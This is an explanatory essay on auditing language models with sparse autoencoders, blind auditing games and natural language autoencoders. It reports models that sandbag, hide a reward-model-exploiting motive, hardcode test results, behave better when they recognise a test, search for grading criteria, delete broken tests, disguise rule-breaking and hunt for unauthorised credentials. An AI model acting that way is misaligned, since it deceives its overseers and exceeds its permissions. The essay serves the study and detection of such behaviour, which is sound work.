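There is strong evidence that adding the assistant features protects a model, but this is weaker evidence that their decrease caused the misalignment. Adding a feature can help even if its loss did not cause the problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. If the decrease mattered, it probably did so in combination with the increase in other features, which would explain why subtracting a single assistant feature had so little effect.

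Vetter's group found the same kind of protection in open-weight models. Adding a feature for warnings about safety and consent cut the misalignment rate of Qwen's medical model from 20.74% to 2.50%. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's rate from 27.50% to 1.25%. Neither label would stand out in a search for harmful features, so an audit should rank and label features that decrease as carefully as those that increase.

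### Do better labels mean better steering?

If accurately labelled features were also more likely to control the model, an auditor could use label scores to choose which features to steer. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea on 90 SAEs. They trained 30 for each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average label score and a steering score based on whether the steered answers contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

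Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.298. This is the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token ($\tau$ = 0.54) and slightly negative among those with about 520.

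The researchers then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between an SAE's label score and its percentage improvement was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the features that steer best. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison measures how much each SAE improved, not how well it steered afterwards, and an SAE that steered badly at first had more room to improve.

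Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, while an auditor usually has one SAE and must choose among its features. Arad and colleagues gave each feature they studied in Gemma 2 an input score and an output score, both based on the vocabulary tokens nearest to the feature's decoder direction. The input score is high when those tokens activate the feature, and the output score is high when amplifying the feature makes them more likely. Few features scored highly on both. High input scores were most common in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third.

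Keeping only features with high output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, compared with using unfiltered features. The two- to threefold improvement the researchers describe is relative to an earlier benchmark's scores for SAEs.

In the middle layers, where researchers found the features for misaligned personas, both scores were usually low. The output score measures only a feature's effect on the next token after a short neutral prompt, so filtering by it could easily reject a feature that changes the tone of a whole answer. An auditor still has to steer with such a feature and read what the model writes to find out whether it matters.

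## Usefulness in audits: blind tests and pre-release reviews

A feature dictionary is useful in an audit if the auditor finds something with it that they would otherwise have missed. For a given model and a fixed amount of effort, the gain is

$$U = P(\text{found} \mid \text{other tools and dictionary}) - P(\text{found} \mid \text{other tools})$$

An entry can be correct in every field and still add nothing to $U$. If customers have already complained that the shop's assistant pressures them, the entry for feature 48,213 helps explain the pressure and perhaps remove it, but the auditor already knew about the pressure. $U$ can also be negative, because an auditor who spends a day reading features has one less day to question the model.

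Much of the evidence in earlier sections is about explaining known problems. Wang and colleagues, for example, knew that their GPT-4o models were misaligned before they searched for the features responsible. To measure $U$, researchers need to test auditors on a model whose problem they don't know, and compare those who have the dictionary with those who don't.

### A model with a hidden objective

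Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in March 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. The first stage of its training added synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all the reward models developers use in training. Some were harmless, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

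To win, an auditor has to discover that the model behaves oddly in order to exploit errors it believes reward models make. Noticing an odd behaviour, such as the chocolate, is not enough. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four human teams won. Four teams are too few to show what any single tool contributed, and people who know the answer cannot play again.

In July 2025, Bricken and other Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with automated agents, which can play the game repeatedly. The agents could win with an SAE whose training data included the synthetic documents, but failed with one whose data left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was essentially a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating documents. If so, an auditor who has the data could search it directly.

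Their own version of the game supports this worry. They used a newer agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. When it could search only the pre-training data, it often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they treated that data as the likely source of the problem and spent most of their searches on it.

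An SAE trained on generic text did not reliably raise the agents' success rate in any combination of tools. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. An auditor could label the chocolate feature correctly, show by steering that it puts chocolate into recipes, and still not know why the model behaves that way. The agent and its software differed from those of July 2025, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In both, however, an SAE without the documents in its training data was little help.

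### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' task harder by including models that were not sandbagging (concealing an ability during a test). One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. The team could also give any of these models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

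A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used linear probes (directions fitted to labelled examples) to detect deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

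The second team did not use SAEs during the game, but both teams tried them together afterwards. Taylor and colleagues list SAEs among the techniques that showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that the second team would have won with them. Because everyone knew the answers by then, the test could not support a much stronger conclusion.

An auditor reading a list of changed features could mistake an innocent model for a dishonest one. Training a model to overuse double negatives, for example, will change some features, and these might have labels such as "denial" or "evasive phrasing". In the game, the double negatives caused false alarms from the deception probes. To win, a team also needed evidence that the referee could follow, rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Features with plain-language labels might have been clearer evidence than probes, since the second team found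 the probes' results hard to interpret and validate.

The most effective technique was fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question, which required no interpretation. It restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, the largest controlled comparison, used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or hardcoding expected results so that code passes tests. The models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of training the behaviour, and two ways of then training the model not to confess it.

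An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every run ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, so effort was about the same across runs. The agent then submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The baseline agent could only chat with the model and set its system prompt. Every other agent had this access plus one tool, so the difference between its success rate and the baseline's estimates $U$ for that tool.

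The SAE tool gave the agent a fixed report, prepared in four steps:

1. The researchers ran the model on 50 general prompts and recorded its activations at layer 50.
2. At each token, they took the 50 most active features from a published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, along with their existing labels.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features that it considered low-level or syntactic.
4. It then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers dropped every token that scored below 0.4.

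The coherence filter in step 4 removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove the evidence. If a feature for Russian interests were active on a token alongside unrelated features for grammar and politeness, the token might get a low coherence score and be left out of the report.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Many varied samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
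| Many varied answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three leading tools use a second language model to write large batches of prompts, and none of them uses the audited model's internals. Among the tools that do, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, did better, as did steering with a direction that makes confessions more likely.

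The dictionary clearly seemed to help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when users asked about specific legislation. The baseline agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs and the agent with the SAE report in 8, so $U$ is about 0.44 for this model. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent with the report to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

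There are two reasons to discount this result. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a single comparison, but the researchers chose this example from 56 models, so chance could plausibly have produced a gap of this size in one of them. They had also used this model, along with 11 others, to choose the 0.4 cut-off. Even if the effect is real, the agent did not need an SAE to get it, since it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

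The agents failed in a different way on the model that hardcodes test results. The report contained a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. A person who knew how models cheat on programming tasks might have done better with the same report. *AuditBench* therefore measures the dictionary together with a particular reader, and its researchers expect the gap between having evidence and using it successfully to narrow as agents improve.

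The test also left out the comparison with the original model that model diffing depends on. The report ranked features only by how active they were in the fine-tuned model, so a feature with an activation of 9 in both models would rank above one that had risen from 0 to 3. An auditor could have calculated these changes, because the original Llama model is public. The results are good evidence that a list of a model's most active features adds little for an agent like this one, but they do not show how much a list of changed features would add.

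### Feature comparisons before release

Anthropic has used lists of changed features to audit models before release, and describes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The cards show what an experienced team noticed and what it did next, but they cannot give a success rate, because no one knows what an audit of these models should find.

Anthropic believes that its review of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They compared average feature activations on several sets of prompts between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. An automated pipeline wrote most of the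 feature labels, and people rewrote some of the most interesting ones.

The review focused on four of the features with rewritten labels. The table shows where these four, and one other feature that people had relabelled, ranked among the features that rose most on four tests of misaligned behaviour. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic traps | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
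|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The synthetic traps are invented workplace scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts for these scenarios, so the increase could not have come from the model writing that it was being tested. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents but changed a lot on ordinary chats, where most of the change was in features for the chat format.

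The researchers concluded that the final model represented these scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early snapshot did. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The sexual roleplay feature rose more than any other on the financial crimes test, but the researchers did not include it among those they later steered with. Its rise might reflect the same tendency to treat a scenario as invented, but a reviewer looking for something else might have started with that feature.

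To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, they subtracted ten feature directions from the model's activations, one at a time. These were the four features above and six found in other ways. They did the same with four directions computed without an SAE, each the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. On 100 synthetic traps, the unmodified model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made it say so less often, and subtracting some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%. Ten random features had a smaller effect on what the model said and caused no misbehaviour.

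The effect varied by test, with misbehaviour rising to a few per cent on research sabotage and staying at zero on financial crimes. In longer automated audits, subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one, the model trained a system on real user data marked "do not use", even though it had written that this violated the rules. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depends partly on recognising that it is being tested, so the tests may understate the risk. But even with the most effective directions removed, the final model misbehaved no more than its predecessors, which Anthropic took as a sign that its behaviour had really improved.

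The dictionary contributed to this investigation, but it is hard to credit the discovery to it. As training went on, the model wrote more and more often that it was being tested, and anyone reading the transcripts could see this. The feature comparison added evidence that the model recognized tests before it wrote anything, and it supplied directions to steer with. Directions built from pairs of prompts also worked for steering. In one of Anthropic's examples, subtracting the testing-versus-conversation direction made the model delete incriminating files. An auditor who had only read the transcripts could have built that direction without an SAE.

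The random features came from the whole dictionary, not from the features that had risen, so the comparison does not show that reading the labels helped. Anthropic also reports that the comparison revealed no features for deception or secrecy, but cautions that this does not rule out deception. The caution is sensible because deception features in Gemma mostly stayed inactive while the model lied.

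The review of Claude Opus 4.5 two months later produced a list of features with no clear overall explanation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a section on "unsupervised model diffing" lists features that people picked from the ten that had risen or fallen most on each test.

| Test | Features that rose (rank) | Features that fell (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agreement with users | Assistant hedging (2), scientific explanations of the paranormal (10) | Appreciation and empathy towards users (8) |
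| Research sabotage | Narrative storytelling (8) | Harmful user requests (5), jailbreaks and roleplay (6) |
| Blackmail | Narrative storytelling (2) | AI self-reflection (2), refusal of harmful or manipulative instructions (5), extramarital affairs (9) |

Anthropic interprets the changes on the agreement test as signs that the model had become less sycophantic, which fits the feature labels. It says the significance of the changes on the other tests is unclear, but suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories, which would resemble the finding for Sonnet 4.5. However, Anthropic separately monitored chosen features during part of the training, and those for evaluation awareness and deception did not increase substantially. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version and found that it mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5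 did, though it was slightly better at recognising tests when asked.

These observations are all consistent with the model treating the scenarios as fiction without representing them as tests. Or "narrative storytelling" may be a poor label for the feature. Steering with the feature might have helped to decide between these explanations, but the section reports no such experiment. The fall in a refusal feature on the blackmail test is less alarming given that harmful-content features fell too, since the model may have had less to refuse. Anthropic reports no decision based on this comparison.

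By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic was using the dictionary mainly to search transcripts. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on the training reward. They recorded each feature's highest activation on sampled training transcripts and flagged any transcript in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

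In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, and the missing tool was a bug. Anthropic still worried that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could encourage worse behaviour later.

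Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, which is the clearest practical use of an SAE in any of these cards. But the suspicious actions were also visible in the transcripts. Anthropic does not report how many of its flagged examples a language model reading the same transcripts would have missed, so it is unclear how much the features added.

Comparing features before and after training was less successful for this model. Post-training had made it more likely to cheat on tasks and to take actions nobody had asked for, and the researchers looked for the internal changes responsible. They found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation had shifted and how strongly steering with it affected the behaviour. The effects of individual features also changed during training, which could happen without any change in their average activation.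 In some cases, searching the training data for commands that appeared in the bad behaviour worked better, because training had directly rewarded very similar actions.

The same review shows why the direction of a shift can be hard to interpret. When the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse. Subtracting the feature also stopped the search, but because the model no longer considered that approach. In some other settings, a moderate increase encouraged bad behaviour and a larger one suppressed it. If fine-tuning raised such a feature, an auditor could not tell from the shift alone whether the model had become more reckless or more careful.

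The later card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same monitoring of internal activations that was used for Mythos Preview.

### Comparing models without a dictionary

To find out what fine-tuning changed, an auditor can also give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and have a language model summarise how their answers differ. *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) supports this approach. The comparison needs no SAE or access to the models' activations, and its result is in plain language. However, it misses anything that does not appear in the sampled answers, such as a sleeper agent's triggered behaviour when no prompt contains the trigger.

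*AuditBench* used this method, along with a comparison of activations, to check three of its own models for side effects. The two comparisons showed that the models sometimes digressed or made up information they had no access to, such as their own number of parameters. Nobody had planted these faults, so this is a small example of using model diffing to find unexpected behaviour without an SAE.

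Rare behaviour is a problem for any method that samples answers. In the Sonnet 4.5 review, Anthropic addressed it with logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose only two next tokens are possible. One begins a remark about being tested and has a score of 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one. The other has a score of 4 in both. The remark's probability is about 5% in the old model and 12% in the new one. With $\alpha$ = 1, its score becomes 3 and its probability rises to 27%, so an auditor needs fewer samples to see it. An auditor could have learned of two changes in the amplified Sonnet 4.5 from its text alone. It mentioned being tested more often and earlier on the synthetic traps, and it became blunter, sometimes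 opening with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness is a side effect of training against sycophancy.

A third alternative uses activations without a dictionary. In an October 2025 paper on the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave a language-model agent the differences between two models' activations. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. The raw difference includes whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct, which could be an advantage because the reconstruction error can be large relative to the change. But if a developer has changed a model's tone, refusals and knowledge of chemistry at the same time, the average difference blends the three changes, whereas a dictionary could in principle list them separately.

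### Natural language autoencoders

The most direct rival to a labelled dictionary is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA describes an activation directly in a few short paragraphs of text, so nobody has to label anything. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$. The activation reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

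$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and a penalty during the main training discourages the verbalizer from drifting into gibberish.

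In the hidden-objective game, an agent that could use an NLA but could not search the training data found the motive in 12–15% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the NLA it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's text for that answer, and found the behaviour described there as a known bias of reward models.

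This is a clear gain over the SAE, although the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. However, the two tools started with different information. The researchers trained both on generic text, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had read the documents about the Oxford study, while the SAE had to learn everything from the generic text. An auditor always has the model, so this is no reason to avoid using an NLA, but it suggests that an NLA works partly by drawing on what the model can already put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger cannot describe it. In that case, an SAE might detect something that an NLA would miss.

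The layer also affected what the NLA mentioned. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases.

The Mythos Preview review compares a verbalizer with SAE features on a real model. In one training transcript, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbalizer's text described this as a trick to mislead whatever was checking the work, although the model had written nothing about a checker. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file it had broken, and the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned how the deletion would affect the model's grade. SAE features suggested that the model was knowingly breaking rules in the second case, but no feature for awareness of a grader was active.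 Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because the grading theme appeared on so many tokens, and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their texts often contain false details. One NLA's text about a passage on Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim that recurs on several tokens is more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the input against the input, but cannot check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested this way. An SAE's encoder is simple, so it is less able to add false details, and an auditor can test a feature's label on new text.

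NLAs also take far more computation than SAE features. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Monitoring SAE features takes little enough computation to do throughout training. It makes sense to use SAE features to find suspicious passages and an NLA to describe the activations there.

Researchers can also use SAEs to check what an NLA suggests. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, when it tried several interpretability methods as practical tools. Automated tests had shown that an early version of the model sometimes ignored a tool's results. In one example, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool.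 An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, supported this explanation. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active before the tool call and outweighed one for "ends in 92". Ordinary testing had already found the behaviour, so the SAE added nothing to $U$ as defined at the start of this section, but it made the explanation much easier to believe.

### How realistic are the test models?

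Every controlled test described here used a model that researchers had deliberately given a problem. A common objection is that such models are unusually easy to interpret, because narrow fine-tuning changes a few representations a great deal and these stand out in any comparison. A developer's real post-training changes many things at once, and an unwanted behaviour might be spread thinly across those changes. *AuditBench* acknowledges that the objection may apply to its own models, and cites the activation-difference work by Minder's group as evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable set of representations.

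How often agents identified a model's behaviour depended greatly on how the model was trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it. With the milder of the two kinds of training against confessing, agents identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on these models, averaged over all tools. Other models had learned from example conversations, half of which were ordinary chats with no sign of the behaviour. With the stronger training against confessing, the average rate for these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat the baseline agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour probably represents it in words that a label or a text completion can bring out, but few real problems are likely to come with such descriptions.

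One reply is that a tool should have to work on several kinds of test model, because, as *AuditBench* argues, nobody knows which training method best imitates the models that auditors will face. Test models can also be harder to audit than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so there was no written reasoning about sandbagging to find. They point out that a model that learned to underperform by accident might be easier to catch.

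If test models are too easy, as this objection holds, the striking features found in models with emergent misalignment probably overstate what an auditor would find after ordinary training. But the poor results for SAEs in *AuditBench* then become more worrying. The SAE report added little even for the models trained on documents, where the baseline agent failed about 60% of the time and so had plenty of room to improve. The same report is unlikely to add more for a model whose problem is spread more thinly. A list of actual changes might do better, but no blind test described here has tried one.

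The system cards give some evidence that a list of changed features can remain readable after broad training. Sonnet 4.5 had gone through most of a full post-training run between the two snapshots, and its list still contained features that people could interpret and that affected behaviour. The cards cannot show how much the lists missed. A developer could find out by secretly adding a small amount of data for a known behaviour to an otherwise normal post-training run, then giving one group of reviewers the list of changed features and another group only the models.
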